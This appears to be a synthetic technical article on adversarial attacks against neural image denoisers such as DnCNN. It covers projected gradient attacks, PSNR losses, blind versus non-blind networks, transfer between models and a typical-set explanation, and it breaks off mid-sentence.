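# Adversarial vulnerability of learned denoisers

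## How denoising networks work and what an attack on one is

Image denoising means recovering a clean image from a noisy one. Almost every imaging sensor adds some noise to what it records, and removing that noise is one of the oldest problems in image processing. The most accurate tools today are learned denoisers, which are neural networks trained on pairs of noisy and clean images until their output is close to the clean image.

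Denoising networks can fail in a way that ordinary tests do not reveal. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Image Denoising*, added random noise to a photograph with a roof and a stretch of sky, and a standard network removed it. They then made a small change to the noise, computed against that same network, and ran the network again. This time the output had residue (leftover noise) on the roof and false contours (edges or textures absent from the clean image) in the sky. The change they made is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the input computed to make the network's output as wrong as possible.

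### The task and its best possible answer

The usual model of a noisy image is

y = x + n

where x is the clean image, n the noise and y the picture that the denoiser receives. Each is a list of numbers, one per pixel in a greyscale image, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Each entry of n is an independent random draw from a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The value of σ is the noise strength: at σ = 15, pixels are off by about 15 grey levels in the root-mean-square sense.

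Real sensor noise is more complicated than Gaussian noise. Elad, Kawar and Vaksman (2023), in *Image Denoising*, give several reasons why the field assumes Gaussian noise anyway. Many small physical disturbances add up to something close to a bell curve, random photon counts look Gaussian once they are large enough, and the mathematics becomes much simpler.

To remove noise, a denoiser has to use information about what pictures look like as well as the noise distribution. Given only the noise distribution, the most likely clean image is y itself, because zero is the most likely value of the noise at every pixel. A learned denoiser gets the information about pictures from examples. Engineers take clean photographs, add random noise by computer, and adjust the network f to minimise the average of ‖f(y) − x‖², the squared difference between output and clean image summed over all pixels.

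That loss determines what the network is trained to output. Many clean images could have produced a given y, some more probable than others. In *Denoising*, Milanfar and Delbracio (2024) derive the best output by holding y fixed, writing out the expected squared error of a candidate output, and setting its derivative to zero. The solution is the posterior mean, which is the average of all clean images compatible with the noisy one, weighted by their probability given y.

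Suppose a pixel's surroundings suggest that its true value is equally likely to be 100 or 140. An output of 100 is right half the time and off by 40 the other half, so its expected squared error is 800. An output of 120 is always off by 20, so its expected squared error is only 400. Minimising squared error therefore favours intermediate values, which is why denoised pictures tend to look a little blurred, especially when the noise is strong.

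*Physics Matters in PnP* (2026) explains that nobody can compute the posterior mean for real photographs, so a trained network approximates it. Training moves the network's output towards the posterior mean for the kind of noisy image that random sampling produces. It does not directly constrain the output for other inputs, however close they are to those images.

### Two networks and a classical method

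The network that Yan and colleagues attacked was a DnCNN. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond a Gaussian Denoiser*, built it from 17 to 20 layers of small filters and trained it to predict the noise instead of the picture. Subtracting the prediction R(y) from y gives the denoised image. Because y is the clean picture plus the noise n, the error in the output is n − R(y), which accounts for both kinds of damage in the example. Noise missing from the prediction stays in the picture. If the prediction contains structure that wasn't in the noise, that structure is subtracted from the picture and can leave a false contour.

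DnCNN comes in non-blind and blind versions. A non-blind denoiser is trained for one known noise strength or receives the strength as an input. The non-blind DnCNN uses a separate network for each of σ = 15, 25 and 50. The blind version, DnCNN-B, was trained on images with noise strengths from 0 to 55 and must infer the strength from the image. A year later, Zhang, Zuo and Zhang (2017), in *FFDNet*, covered a wide range of strengths with a single non-blind network by feeding it a map of the noise strength alongside the image. They also pointed out that DnCNN-B works only inside its preset range.

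The classical benchmark is BM3D, which needs no training. Dabov, Foi and colleagues presented it in *Image Denoising by Sparse 3-D Transform-Domain Collaborative Filtering* (2007). It relies on the fact that small blocks of a photograph tend to have near-copies elsewhere in it. The algorithm stacks similar blocks and transforms each stack, which concentrates their shared structure in a few large coefficients. It discards the small coefficients, reverses the transform and averages the overlapping results. A second pass repeats the procedure, using the first result as a guide.

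### Reading the decibels

Papers on denoising report quality as peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels (dB):

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255 / RMSE)

RMSE, the root-mean-square error, is the square root of the average squared pixel difference between the output and the clean image. Higher PSNR is better. A 6 dB gain in PSNR means roughly half the RMSE, and a 20 dB gain means one tenth.

On twelve standard test images with noise of 15 grey levels, Yan and colleagues measured an average of 32.78 dB for DnCNN-B. The average fell to 26.25 dB when part of the noise was adversarial, even though the total noise was no stronger. A value of d decibels corresponds to an error of 255 / 10^(d/20) grey levels, so these averages correspond to errors of about 5.9 and 12.4 grey levels.

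In the noisy input, noise of 15 grey levels corresponds to 24.61 dB, the figure that Tampere University's BM3D home page, *Image and video denoising by sparse 3D transform-domain collaborative filtering*, lists for such images. The network normally reduces this error of 15 to 5.9, but under attack its output is still off by 12.4.

Differences between good denoisers are far smaller than this. In the DnCNN paper's test on 68 photographs at σ = 25, BM3D reached 28.57 dB, non-blind DnCNN 29.23 and DnCNN-B 29.16. In grey levels, the error fell from about 9.5 to 8.8 or 8.9. This was a notable gain, since few earlier methods had beaten BM3D by more than 0.3 dB on average. The two studies used different images and noise strengths, so only the order of magnitude can be compared, but the loss from the attack was roughly ten times DnCNN's gain.

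PSNR is calculated from the average error over the whole picture, so one faint false contour across an otherwise clean sky barely changes it, although a viewer may notice the contour at once.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Training looks for network parameters that make the error small. An attack keeps the parameters fixed and looks for an input that makes the error large:

maximise ‖f(y + δ) − x‖² over all perturbations δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

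Here δ is the perturbation, ‖δ‖ is its size, and ρ is the budget, the largest size allowed. Yan and colleagues also require the entries of δ to average to zero. Otherwise an attack could lower the PSNR by making the whole picture slightly brighter, which is hardly a failure to remove noise.

This is a white-box attack, which means the attacker needs full access to the network and its gradients. The formula also uses the clean image x, which someone tampering with a real scan or photograph would rarely have. The attack is best treated as a way to measure the worst case, with the clean image as the reference.

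The standard way to approach the problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established it for image classifiers, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. Despite its name, the method uses gradient ascent, because the attacker wants to increase the error. Yan and colleagues' version for denoisers works as follows.

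1. Start with δ = 0, the ordinary noisy image.
2. Run the network on y + δ and measure the squared error against x.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives for every pixel the direction and rate at which a small change there would raise the error.
4. Move δ a short way along the gradient.
5. Subtract the average of δ from every entry, so that overall brightness stays put.
6. If δ now exceeds the budget, scale it down until it fits.
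7. Clip any pixel of y + δ that has left the valid range, and return to step 2.

Steps 5 and 6 project δ back into the permitted set after each move. δ can start at zero because no denoiser is perfect, so the output already differs slightly from x, and the gradient gives a direction that increases the difference. Yan and colleagues ran only five rounds.

A successful run proves that a damaging perturbation exists, but a failed run doesn't prove that none does, since a longer or better search might have found one. For classifiers, some evidence suggests that PGD finds perturbations close to the worst that gradient methods can find. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They could not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss.

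### What a budget permits

Attack budgets come in two kinds, and the same number allows different changes under each. A root-mean-square budget limits the typical size of the change over the whole image. Yan and colleagues used root-mean-square budgets of 5 and 7 grey levels. A per-pixel budget limits the change at every pixel. *Evaluating Similitude and Robustness of Deep Image Denoising Models via Adversarial Attack* (Ning, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used a per-pixel budget of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 3 grey levels.

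A perturbation that stays within 3 grey levels at every pixel also has a root-mean-square size of at most 3, but one with a root-mean-square size of 3 can exceed 3 grey levels at some pixels. With a root-mean-square budget of 7, an attack may leave 99 per cent of the pixels alone and change the remaining 1 per cent by 70 grey levels each, enough to redraw a small patch of the picture. Under a per-pixel budget, the attack has to spread its changes out instead. PGD's projection step also differs under a per-pixel budget, trimming each entry of δ that exceeds the limit and leaving the others unchanged.

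### Local gain

How much damage a given budget can do depends on the local gain, the size of the change in the output divided by the size of the small input change that caused it:

‖f(y + δ) − f(y)‖ / ‖δ‖

At a gain of 0.1, the network suppresses nine tenths of the perturbation. At a gain of 1, the output changes by as much as the input did, and above 1 the network amplifies the change. Even a gain of 1 can be a failure for a denoiser, because the whole perturbation may remain in the output. The gain depends on the image y and on the direction of δ, which is its pattern of increases and decreases across the pixels, regardless of its overall size.

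A function's Lipschitz constant is its largest gain between any two inputs. Shukla and Nair (2026), in *Provably Contractive and High-Quality Denoisers for Convergent Restoration*, call a denoiser contractive if this constant is below 1, which means no perturbation can be larger in the output than in the input. Neither DnCNN nor Restormer, a more recent and more accurate network, is guaranteed to be contractive. A low gain alone doesn't make a denoiser good, since a program that returns the same grey image for every input has a gain of zero.

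A high gain is not always a defect of training. When two clean images are almost equally probable given y, a small change in y can favor one of them, and the posterior mean then moves toward that image. The gain of the posterior mean is related to the spread of the clean images that remain possible, and *On the Posterior Distribution in Denoising* (2023) uses this relation to measure uncertainty. An attack might therefore exploit either a difference between the network and the ideal denoiser or a sensitivity that both share.

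### Why random tests miss the worst direction

A denoiser with an excellent average score can still have a very high gain in some direction because images have so many dimensions. A 256 × 256 greyscale image has 65,536. Random noise spreads its energy evenly over all of them, so each direction receives on average 1/65,536 of the total.

Suppose a network has a gain of 3 along a single direction and otherwise behaves like the DnCNN above, with an error of 5.9 grey levels on noise of strength 15. On random noise, that direction contributes a root-mean-square error of 3 × 15 / 256, or about 0.18 grey levels. These errors add as squares, so the total rises from 5.900 to 5.903 and the PSNR falls by less than a hundredth of a decibel. No benchmark would detect this, and correcting it would barely reduce the training loss. But a perturbation of 7 grey levels placed entirely along that direction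 changes the output by 21.

Random noise will not produce such a perturbation, even if many more images are tested. The component of the noise along a chosen direction is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 15, and the perturbation has a length of 7 × 256 = 1,792 in the same units, or about 119 standard deviations.

Average error does limit the number of bad directions. By the same arithmetic, a hundred of them with a gain of 3 would lower the score by a little under 0.4 dB, and a thousand would lower it by nearly 3 dB, which anyone would notice. A denoiser can therefore score well on random noise and still have a few dozen very bad directions among tens of thousands.

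Ning and colleagues likewise argue that images have so many dimensions that randomly drawn neighbours of a noisy image may miss the behaviour that matters. To check whether their attack worked merely by making the noise stronger, they generated plain Gaussian noise as strong as the noise in the attacked image. The network removed this Gaussian noise normally.

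## Direct attacks on denoisers trained with Gaussian noise

The first broad test of denoisers under attack was *Deep Image Destruction* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). It covered 16 networks that turn one image into another, including three versions of the denoiser DnCNN. The others did tasks such as colouring greyscale photographs, sharpening or enlarging pictures, and turning horses into zebras. Small perturbations badly damaged the output of most of the networks, but not that of the three denoisers.

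Choi and colleagues perturbed clean photographs. Within two years, two other groups seriously degraded the performance of the same kind of network by perturbing noisy photographs.

### Perturbing clean photographs

Choi and colleagues' main attack takes a clean photograph and searches for a change of at most 8 grey levels per pixel that moves the network's output as far as possible from its normal output. It runs for 50 steps, each of which shifts every pixel by 0.16 grey levels in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. They tested the denoisers with this attack on 68 photographs.

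To compare such different tasks, the study divides one PSNR by another. Q_i compares the attacked input with the original input, and Q_o compares the two outputs that the network produces from them:

vulnerability index = Q_i / Q_o

An index above 1 means that the output changed more than the input. Most of the networks scored well above 1, but DnCNN did not. Choi and colleagues attribute this difference to the networks' tasks. In their account, a denoiser learns to remove whatever does not belong to the picture, including the perturbation. A network that sharpens or colours has to add information that the input lacks, and it amplifies the perturbation in the process.

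An index near 1 is limited evidence of safety, because it corresponds to a local gain near 1, where the output changes about as much as the input. DnCNN did not amplify the perturbation much, but it may not have removed any of it. A denoiser that removed nine tenths of the perturbation would have an output PSNR 20 dB above the input PSNR, for example 50 dB against 30 dB, and would score 0.6.

These networks also had little noise to remove. Two of the three were blind and were trained on noise levels starting at zero, so they should return a clean photograph almost unchanged, including any faint perturbation added to it.

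Ning and colleagues later compared attacks starting from a clean image with attacks starting from a noisy one. On the clean image, they ran ten steps and allowed each pixel to change by up to 40 grey levels (0.157 on the 0 to 1 scale). They chose this large budget so that the perturbation alone would be about as strong as the Gaussian noise in their other tests. The PSNR after denoising barely fell, although the output contained more artefacts. On the noisy image, five steps with a budget of only 3 grey levels lowered the PSNR significantly. They conclude that the attack works on the noise, not the image content. The comparison is an illustration without averages over a test set, but it agrees with the findings of Choi and colleagues.

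### ObsAtk, an attack on noisy images

Yan and colleagues call their method ObsAtk, short for observation-based zero-mean attack, where the observation is the noisy image y. The attack runs five steps of the projected gradient procedure described earlier. How the results should be interpreted depends on two features of its design.

Yan and colleagues limited the total noise in their attacks. They trained their own DnCNN-B on noise strengths from 0 to 25, a narrower range than the original network's 0 to 55. If they had added a perturbation to an image that already had noise of strength 25, the network might have failed just because the total noise was too strong for it. So they made the random noise weaker to leave room for the perturbation. For an attack with a root-mean-square budget of 7 at noise level 15, the random noise has a strength of 8, so by the triangle inequality the combined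 noise cannot exceed 15.

This keeps the strength of the noise within the trained range, but it does not keep the noise Gaussian. Yan and colleagues tested part of this difference with uniform noise of the same strength. Although the network had never trained on uniform noise, it reached 32.81 dB at noise level 15 on Set12, a set of twelve standard test images, compared with 32.78 dB for Gaussian noise. Changing the distribution of individual noise values is therefore harmless when the values remain independent. The attack does its damage through how the values are arranged across the image.

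The other feature is the zero-mean rule, which requires the perturbation to average zero over the whole picture. Without it, an attacker could use the full budget of 7 to brighten every pixel. If the denoiser passed this shift straight to its output, the total error would rise from the usual 5.9 grey levels to about 9.1, and the PSNR would fall from 32.78 to roughly 28.9 dB. The rule still allows a perturbation to brighten one half of the picture and darken the other.

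In each round, ObsAtk enforces the rule first and the budget second. Projecting onto one set and then onto another does not usually give the nearest point that lies in both. Yan and colleagues prove that in this case it does. A short way to see why uses Pythagoras' theorem. Let δ′ be the perturbation after the average has gone. For any zero-mean candidate z,

‖δ − z‖² = ‖δ − δ′‖² + ‖δ′ − z‖²

The first term on the right is the same for every z, so the candidate closest to δ is also the one closest to δ′. If δ′ exceeds the budget, scaling it down to the budget gives that candidate and keeps its average at zero. If the scaling came first, the subtraction would shrink a perturbation that already fitted the budget, leaving part of the budget unused.

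### What the attack did to DnCNN-B

The table gives the average PSNR of the ordinarily trained DnCNN-B on Set12 and on Set68, a set of 68 photographs. The last column expresses the Set12 average as a root-mean-square error in grey levels.

| Noise level | Random part | Computed part | Set12 (dB) | Set68 (dB) | Set12 error (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 0 | 32.78 | 31.68 | 5.9 |
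| 15 | 12 | 3 | 28.50 | 27.98 | 9.6 |
| 15 | 10 | 5 | 26.91 | 26.66 | 11.5 |
| 15 | 8 | 7 | 26.25 | 26.08 | 12.4 |
| 25 | 25 | 0 | 30.39 | 29.16 | 7.7 |
| 25 | 22 | 3 | 26.51 | 26.20 | 12.1 |
| 25 | 20 | 5 | 24.32 | 24.26 | 15.5 |
| 25 | 18 | 7 | 22.96 | 23.12 | 18.1 |

Yan and colleagues trained the network three times, and the standard deviation between runs never exceeded 0.18 dB in these tests. The losses, between 3 and 7.4 dB, are therefore too large to come from variation between training runs. A colour version of the network did no better, and on 68 colour photographs at level 15, a budget of 7 lowered its average from 33.98 to 27.84 dB.

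Not all of these perturbations are small. At level 15 with a budget of 7, the computed part is nearly as large as the random part of 8. The attacker has replaced almost half of the ordinary noise, so calling this a slight change would be misleading. The rows with a budget of 3 are better evidence that small perturbations do harm. At level 15, the computed part then has about 6 per cent of the summed energy of the two parts, and the network still loses 4.3 dB on Set12. At level 25, the share is below 2 per cent and the loss is 3.9 dB.

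The rows also do not isolate the effect of the budget, because as the computed part grows from 3 to 7, the random part shrinks by the same amount. Less random noise makes denoising easier, which is one reason the damage at level 15 flattens out.

For the same reason, the attacked images are often cleaner than their nominal level suggests. The noise reaches the nominal 15, its maximum, only if the random and computed parts have exactly the same pattern. If the two are uncorrelated, their energies add, and the combined strength is √(8² + 7²), or about 10.6. The output has an error of 12.4, so in that case the denoiser has made the picture worse.

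In the attacked pictures, false contours stand out most in smooth areas, such as the sky in the first example. Ning, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Transferability in Deep Denoising Models*, likewise describe an attacked DnCNN that filled flat regions with texture.

### Does the network pass the perturbation on or amplify it?

Yan and colleagues do not report local gains, but their averages allow a rough estimate. The triangle inequality gives

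‖f(y + δ) − f(y)‖ ≥ ‖f(y + δ) − x‖ − ‖f(y) − x‖

The two quantities on the right are the errors with and without the attack. At level 15 with a budget of 7, the output must have moved by at least 12.4 − 5.9 = 6.5 grey levels, so the gain is at least 6.5 / 7, or about 0.9. At level 25, the same calculation gives a gain of at least (18.1 − 7.7) / 7, or about 1.5.

The estimate is approximate because it takes an inequality that holds for each image and applies it to averages. It is also conservative, because it uses 5.9, the network's error on noise of strength 15, as the starting error. The image before the attack had noise of strength only 8, on which the error should be smaller, and a smaller starting error would mean a larger movement and a higher gain.

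For comparison, with purely random noise, the ratio of output error to input noise is about 0.4 (5.9 / 15) at level 15 and about 0.3 at level 25. Part of that error is lost detail rather than leftover noise. The denoiser therefore suppresses most random noise but hardly any of a computed perturbation.

A gain of 0.9 would mean that the network lets most of the perturbation through, and a gain of 1.5 would mean that it enlarges the perturbation by half. At level 25 the evidence favours amplification. At level 15 the result for the largest budget is compatible with either, but the smaller budgets do show amplification, with gains of at least 1.2 for a budget of 3 and 1.1 for a budget of 5 by the same calculation. On Set68 the bounds are somewhat lower, from about 0.9 to 1.3 over all six attacks.

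These figures are minimums, and the true gains are probably higher. The inequality is exact only if the change in the output has the same pattern as the existing error. If the change were unrelated to that error, their squared sizes would add, and the gains for a budget of 7 would be about 1.6 at level 15 and 2.3 at level 25.

Either way, the amplification is modest. At a gain of 2, a perturbation of half a grey level changes the output by one grey level, which nobody would notice. An attacker needs a perturbation of several grey levels to visibly damage the whole picture. Still, gains of 1 or more show that DnCNN-B as trained here is not contractive.

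### Blind and non-blind networks under the same attack

Yan and colleagues' greyscale results all concern one design, the blind denoiser DnCNN-B. Ning and colleagues attacked six networks with a method they call denoising-PGD. They ran it for five steps on Set12, with random noise of strength 25 and a budget of about 3 grey levels per pixel. Unlike ObsAtk, it does not require the perturbation to average to zero, and it adds the perturbation without first weakening the random noise. If the noise and the perturbation are uncorrelated, this raises the total noise only from 25 to about 25.2. In the control with plain Gaussian noise, mentioned earlier, such a rise did no harm.

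| Network | Kind | Gaussian noise (dB) | Under attack (dB) | Loss (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DnCNN | non-blind | 30.40 | 29.47 | 0.9 |
| ECNDNet | non-blind | 30.38 | 29.51 | 0.9 |
| DeamNet | unfolding | 30.80 | 29.53 | 1.3 |
| DPIR | plug-and-play | 30.94 | 28.80 | 2.1 |
| RDDCNN-B | blind | 30.39 | 26.50 | 3.9 |
| DnCNN-B | blind | 30.31 | 25.78 | 4.5 |

ECNDNet and RDDCNN-B are convolutional networks that build on DnCNN. DPIR and DeamNet combine a network with a classical optimisation method. DPIR is a plug-and-play method, in which an iterative algorithm calls a trained denoiser as one of its steps. DeamNet is an unfolding method, in which the iterations of such an algorithm become the layers of a single network trained as a whole.

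The gap between blind and non-blind networks is the clearest pattern in the table. DnCNN and DnCNN-B have almost the same design, and their scores on ordinary noise differ by less than 0.1 dB. Under attack, DnCNN loses 0.9 dB and DnCNN-B loses 4.5 dB, a difference that benchmark scores would not reveal. The structural similarity index, which equals 1 for identical images, fell from 0.86 to 0.82 for DnCNN and from 0.86 to 0.61 for DnCNN-B.

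The two networks are nearly identical in design, so the large difference between them more likely comes from the range of noise strengths used in training. A blind network has to infer the noise strength from the image, and a perturbation can also distort that estimate.

Yan and colleagues' tests offer a check on the blind result. At noise level 25 with a root-mean-square budget of 3, their DnCNN-B fell from 30.39 to 26.51 dB on the same twelve images. This is a loss of 3.9 dB, compared with 4.5 dB in Ning and colleagues' tests. The agreement is good given that the two groups trained their networks separately and used different attacks, and that Ning and colleagues allowed more total noise in theirs. By the same triangle inequality, the gain is at least 1.4 in Yan and colleagues' study and at least 1.7 in Ning and colleagues'.

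The smaller loss of the non-blind DnCNN, 0.9 dB, does not prove that it suppresses the perturbation. Its error rose from about 7.7 to 8.6 grey levels, so the gain was at least 0.3. If the change in the output was unrelated to the existing error, the gain was about 1.2, which would mean that the network amplified the perturbation.

Ning and colleagues' results for individual pictures show how much the decibel loss under attack depends on the network's accuracy before the attack. DnCNN-B lost 5.8 dB on a picture of a house with large smooth surfaces and only 2.5 dB on the well-known picture of Barbara, who wears striped cloth. The network removes noise from the house much more accurately to begin with, so the same additional error causes a larger decibel loss there. If the additional error is treated as independent of the existing error, the damage was similar, at about 9.7 grey levels for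 the house and 8.7 for Barbara.

A difference of a few tenths of a dB between two networks in the table means little, because Set12 has only twelve images and the same paper gives average losses of 0.8 and 4.0 dB in separate tables for the two versions of DnCNN. A difference of 3 dB is too large to come from such variation.

Ning and colleagues also tested whether the attack depended on slightly distorting the noise distribution. Their standard attack starts from a small perturbation drawn from a uniform distribution. In a variant, they started from Gaussian values and limited the overall size of the noise, which brought the distribution of the combined noise closer to Gaussian. On their example picture, the loss fell from 1.06 to 0.81 dB, so most of the effect remained.

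Colour images show a similar gap, though the two results come from separate studies. Ning and colleagues attacked the non-blind FFDNet with a much larger budget of 0.055, or about 14 grey levels per pixel, and it lost an average of 0.9 dB on three pictures. At the same noise level, Yan and colleagues' blind colour network lost 5.2 dB under an attack with a root-mean-square budget of 7.

### Current restoration networks

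These studies from 2021 to 2023 mostly concern older networks. DnCNN dates from 2016, and image restoration has since moved to much larger models. Restormer, for example, is a transformer with 26 million parameters, about 40 times as many as DnCNN.

DnCNN is the older design, but it is still competitive at removing Gaussian noise, so the attacks on it do not target an obsolete denoiser. Shukla and Nair trained DnCNN and Restormer on the same 500 photographs. On Set12 at noise level 15, DnCNN reached 32.82 dB and Restormer reached 32.69 dB. On colour photographs at the same noise level, Restormer led by about 0.2 dB.

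The larger network does not resist attack either. Shukla and Nair computed perturbations from the gradient of the loss and found that, as the perturbation grew, the outputs of DnCNN and Restormer changed much faster than that of their own contractive network. The two unconstrained networks also lost quality under ordinary changes not designed as attacks. Saving the noisy image as a JPEG at 90 per cent quality degraded Restormer's output, and storing the colour information at reduced resolution degraded DnCNN's.

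Attacks degrade networks that sharpen blurred photographs far more than they degrade denoisers. In *Beware of Aliases*, Agnihotri, Grabinski and colleagues (2024) ran white-box attacks on deblurring versions of Restormer and of NAFNet, a convolutional network of the same generation, changing each pixel by at most about 8 grey levels. Under 20 steps of CosPGD, a variant of PGD for tasks with an output at every pixel, Restormer fell from 31.99 to 7.59 dB and NAFNet from 32.87 to 5.81 dB, which correspond to errors above 100 grey levels. The minimum gains are about 12 for Restormer and 16 for NAFNet, while those for DnCNN-B were all below 2.

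Agnihotri and colleagues' analysis of the training images suggests why the tasks differ so much. Blurring weakens the fine detail of a picture, so a deblurring network has to strengthen it, and it also amplifies a perturbation made of fine detail. A denoiser suppresses such a perturbation because it has to weaken the fine detail that noise adds to a picture. This fits what Choi and colleagues had proposed in 2021. Denoisers' gains under attack are high for networks that should suppress noise, but low for image restoration networks.

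Agnihotri and colleagues also tested attacks of 5, 10 and 20 steps. In FSNet, another deblurring network, the artefacts became more pronounced beyond ten steps. Five-step results such as those for DnCNN may therefore understate the damage, although findings from a deblurring network may not fully carry over to a denoiser.

### How much access an attacker needs

Most of these attacks use the network, its gradients and the clean image, but none of the three is strictly necessary.

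Of the inputs these attacks need, the clean image is the easiest to replace. ObsAtk and denoising-PGD push the output away from the clean image x, whereas Choi and colleagues' attack pushes it away from the network's normal output, which any attacker with the network can compute. For a noisy picture, the normal output is close to the clean image. DnCNN-B's output at noise level 15 is within about 6 grey levels of it, so a perturbation that moves the output far from one will usually move it far from the other.

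An attacker can also work without access to the system's gradients. *Lipschitz-Controlled Flow Matching for Robust Image Restoration* (2026) tests face restoration with SPSA, an attack that only requires running the system and looking at the result. SPSA runs the system twice, once with a random pattern added to all the pixels and once with it subtracted, and uses the difference between the results to estimate how fast the error rises in that direction. Repeating this with many patterns gives an approximate gradient.

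The method is slower than using a true gradient, but it suits generative systems that build their output in many stages. The 2026 tests cover several of these systems, along with more direct face restorers such as GFPGAN and CodeFormer, on 3,000 pairs of degraded and clean faces. Restoring a face from a badly degraded photograph is a different task from removing Gaussian noise, so the results cannot replace tests of denoisers. The tests do apply the same kind of attack to the generative models that now compete with networks like Restormer.

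An attacker can even compute the perturbation on a different network from the target. A perturbation computed on DnCNN lowers the performance of SwinIR, a transformer with a quite different design, by about 1 dB on the same twelve images.

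## Attacks that carry over between denoisers, and the part played by noise strength

The SwinIR result is an example of transfer, in which a perturbation computed for one network also damages another. Transfer lets an attacker use a public network to prepare an attack on a private one. It also offers evidence about the cause of the weakness, because a perturbation that damages two networks must exploit something they share. Ning and colleagues argue that the shared factor is the Gaussian noise used in training, which has almost exactly the same strength in every example. Their argument explains some of the evidence on networks trained at a single noise strength, but not the much larger losses of blind networks.

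### Perturbations computed on DnCNN

In 2023, Ning and colleagues computed perturbations on the non-blind DnCNN and then ran other denoisers on the same attacked images. As in their direct attacks, the noise strength was 25 and the budget was about 3 grey levels per pixel. The perturbations also degraded FFDNet, the plug-and-play method DPIR and the blind DnCNN-B. A year later, they added SwinIR and CTNet, which combines a transformer with convolutional layers, to the comparison. The table gives averages on Set12 for ordinarily trained networks.

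| Network | Kind | Gaussian noise (dB) | With DnCNN's perturbations (dB) | Loss (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DnCNN | convolutional, non-blind | 30.39 | 29.51 | 0.9 |
| DnCNN-B | convolutional, blind | 30.34 | 29.39 | 0.9 |
| SwinIR | transformer | 30.4 | 29.4 | 1.0 |
| DeamNet | unfolding | 30.69 | 29.61 | 1.1 |
| CTNet | transformer, non-blind | 30.83 | 29.71 | 1.1 |

The attack did not use the other four networks, but they lost at least as much as DnCNN. DeamNet lost 1.3 dB under a direct attack, so the transferred perturbations did most of the damage that a direct attack can do.

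SwinIR's losses ranged from 0.5 dB on a picture of a parrot to 2.3 dB on the picture of a house. As with the direct attacks, the damage varied less when measured in grey levels. It was about 3 grey levels for the parrot and 4 for the house, assuming the added error is independent of the existing error.

Perturbations computed with PGD carry over much less well between image classifiers than between denoisers, so Ning and colleagues looked for an explanation in the denoisers rather than the attack. They considered three things that the denoisers might share: their design, their training pictures and the artificial noise added to those pictures. SwinIR's design is very different from DnCNN's, which counts against design as the cause. To test the role of the training pictures, they trained one DnCNN on animals and another on landscapes. Perturbations computed on either network also degraded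 the other's output, which left the artificial noise as the remaining candidate. The paper shows this result with example pictures and gives no averages.

This process of elimination is inconclusive because the list of possible causes is incomplete. All good denoisers approximate much the same ideal output, so they would share any sensitivity the ideal denoiser has, whatever noise they were trained on. Photographs of animals and landscapes also share many features, such as smooth surfaces bounded by edges. The experiments make the training noise a plausible cause but don't rule out these others.

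Perturbations do not carry over between all kinds of denoisers. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) tested inaudible perturbations and found that those made for one speech denoiser had almost no effect on denoisers of a different design, or even on differently trained versions of the same network, Demucs. The requirement to stay inaudible may explain this, since the paper contrasts its result with earlier work in which audible perturbations did transfer.

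### Harm along the direction of the noise

Ning and colleagues treated each image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. To see which perturbations do harm, they examined a plane around a noisy image. One axis is the direction of the image's existing noise, and the other is the part of the computed perturbation at right angles to that noise. They moved the image around circles in this plane, with radii up to the size of the original perturbation, and measured the output at each point.

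The harmful points formed a single arc, and both papers conclude that the worst direction is along the existing noise. Moving in this direction scales up the noise at every pixel by the same factor.

Ning and colleagues (2024) put the noise at 0° and found no loss between 90° and 270°. Ning and colleagues (2023) reported a harmful arc from 30° to 150°. The text of the 2023 paper also puts the noise at 0°, which would centre the harm at right angles to the noise, but its formula puts the noise at 90°. If the formulas are correct, the two papers agree that the harmful arc is centred on the noise, extending about 60° to either side in the 2023 paper and less than 90° in the 2024 paper.

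Geometry suggests why the arc would lie there. If noise of strength 25 receives a push of size 3 at an angle θ, the combined strength is

√(25² + 3² + 2 × 25 × 3 × cos θ)

| Angle between push and noise | Combined strength (grey levels) |
|---|---|
| 0° | 28.0 |
| 60° | 26.6 |
| 90° | 25.2 |
| 120° | 23.6 |
| 180° | 22.0 |

The push is harmful in the direction that makes the noise clearly stronger. Experiments without any attack show the same asymmetry. In the FFDNet paper, Zhang and colleagues set DnCNN, FFDNet and BM3D for a fixed noise strength and tested them on 68 photographs with noise from 0 to 50. PSNR stayed about the same while the true noise was weaker than the setting, and began to fall once the noise was stronger.

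Ning and colleagues found similar arcs for all twelve pictures and for six networks, including two blind ones. They take this to mean that the harm depends on the noise, not the picture. The effect is also local. Putting a computed perturbation into a single patch of 50 × 50 pixels degraded the output in that patch, and a 30 × 30 piece cut from a perturbation for the whole image had the same effect.

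They also report that harmful perturbations form one connected region. For one picture, they drew two independent noise samples, n₁ and n₂, and computed a perturbation for each, v₁ and v₂. They then mixed the attacked noises in varying proportions λ:

√λ (n₁ + v₁) + √(1 − λ) (n₂ + v₂)

Every mixture damaged the output, whereas mixtures of the plain noises n₁ and n₂ lay outside the harmful region.

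This would be expected if the harm came from stronger noise. Independent noise samples with this many pixels are almost perpendicular, so the squared strength of a mixture is close to the weighted average of the two squared strengths. If both attacked noises have a strength of 27, so does every mixture of them. But these slices cover only two or three dimensions of a space of 65,536, and they were chosen to contain perturbations that the attack had already found. They cannot show that the whole set of harmful perturbations is connected, or that no harmful directions exist outside them.

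### The typical-set explanation

Ning and colleagues explain these findings with the typical set, a concept from information theory. A long list of independent random numbers almost always has a probability density close to a predictable value. The typical set contains the lists for which this holds. For a noise sample n with N pixels and density p, the condition is

|−(1/N) ln p(n) − h| ≤ ε

where h is the entropy of the noise at one pixel and ε is a small tolerance. With Gaussian noise of strength σ, the left side simplifies to

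½ |‖n‖² / (Nσ²) − 1|

A sample n is therefore typical when its mean square lies between (1 − 2ε)σ² and (1 + 2ε)σ². The typical set is a thin shell around a sphere of radius σ√N, and whether n belongs to it depends only on the length of n.

The shell is very thin even for a small patch. A 50 × 50 patch has 2,500 pixels, and at σ = 25 the root-mean-square size of its noise varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about

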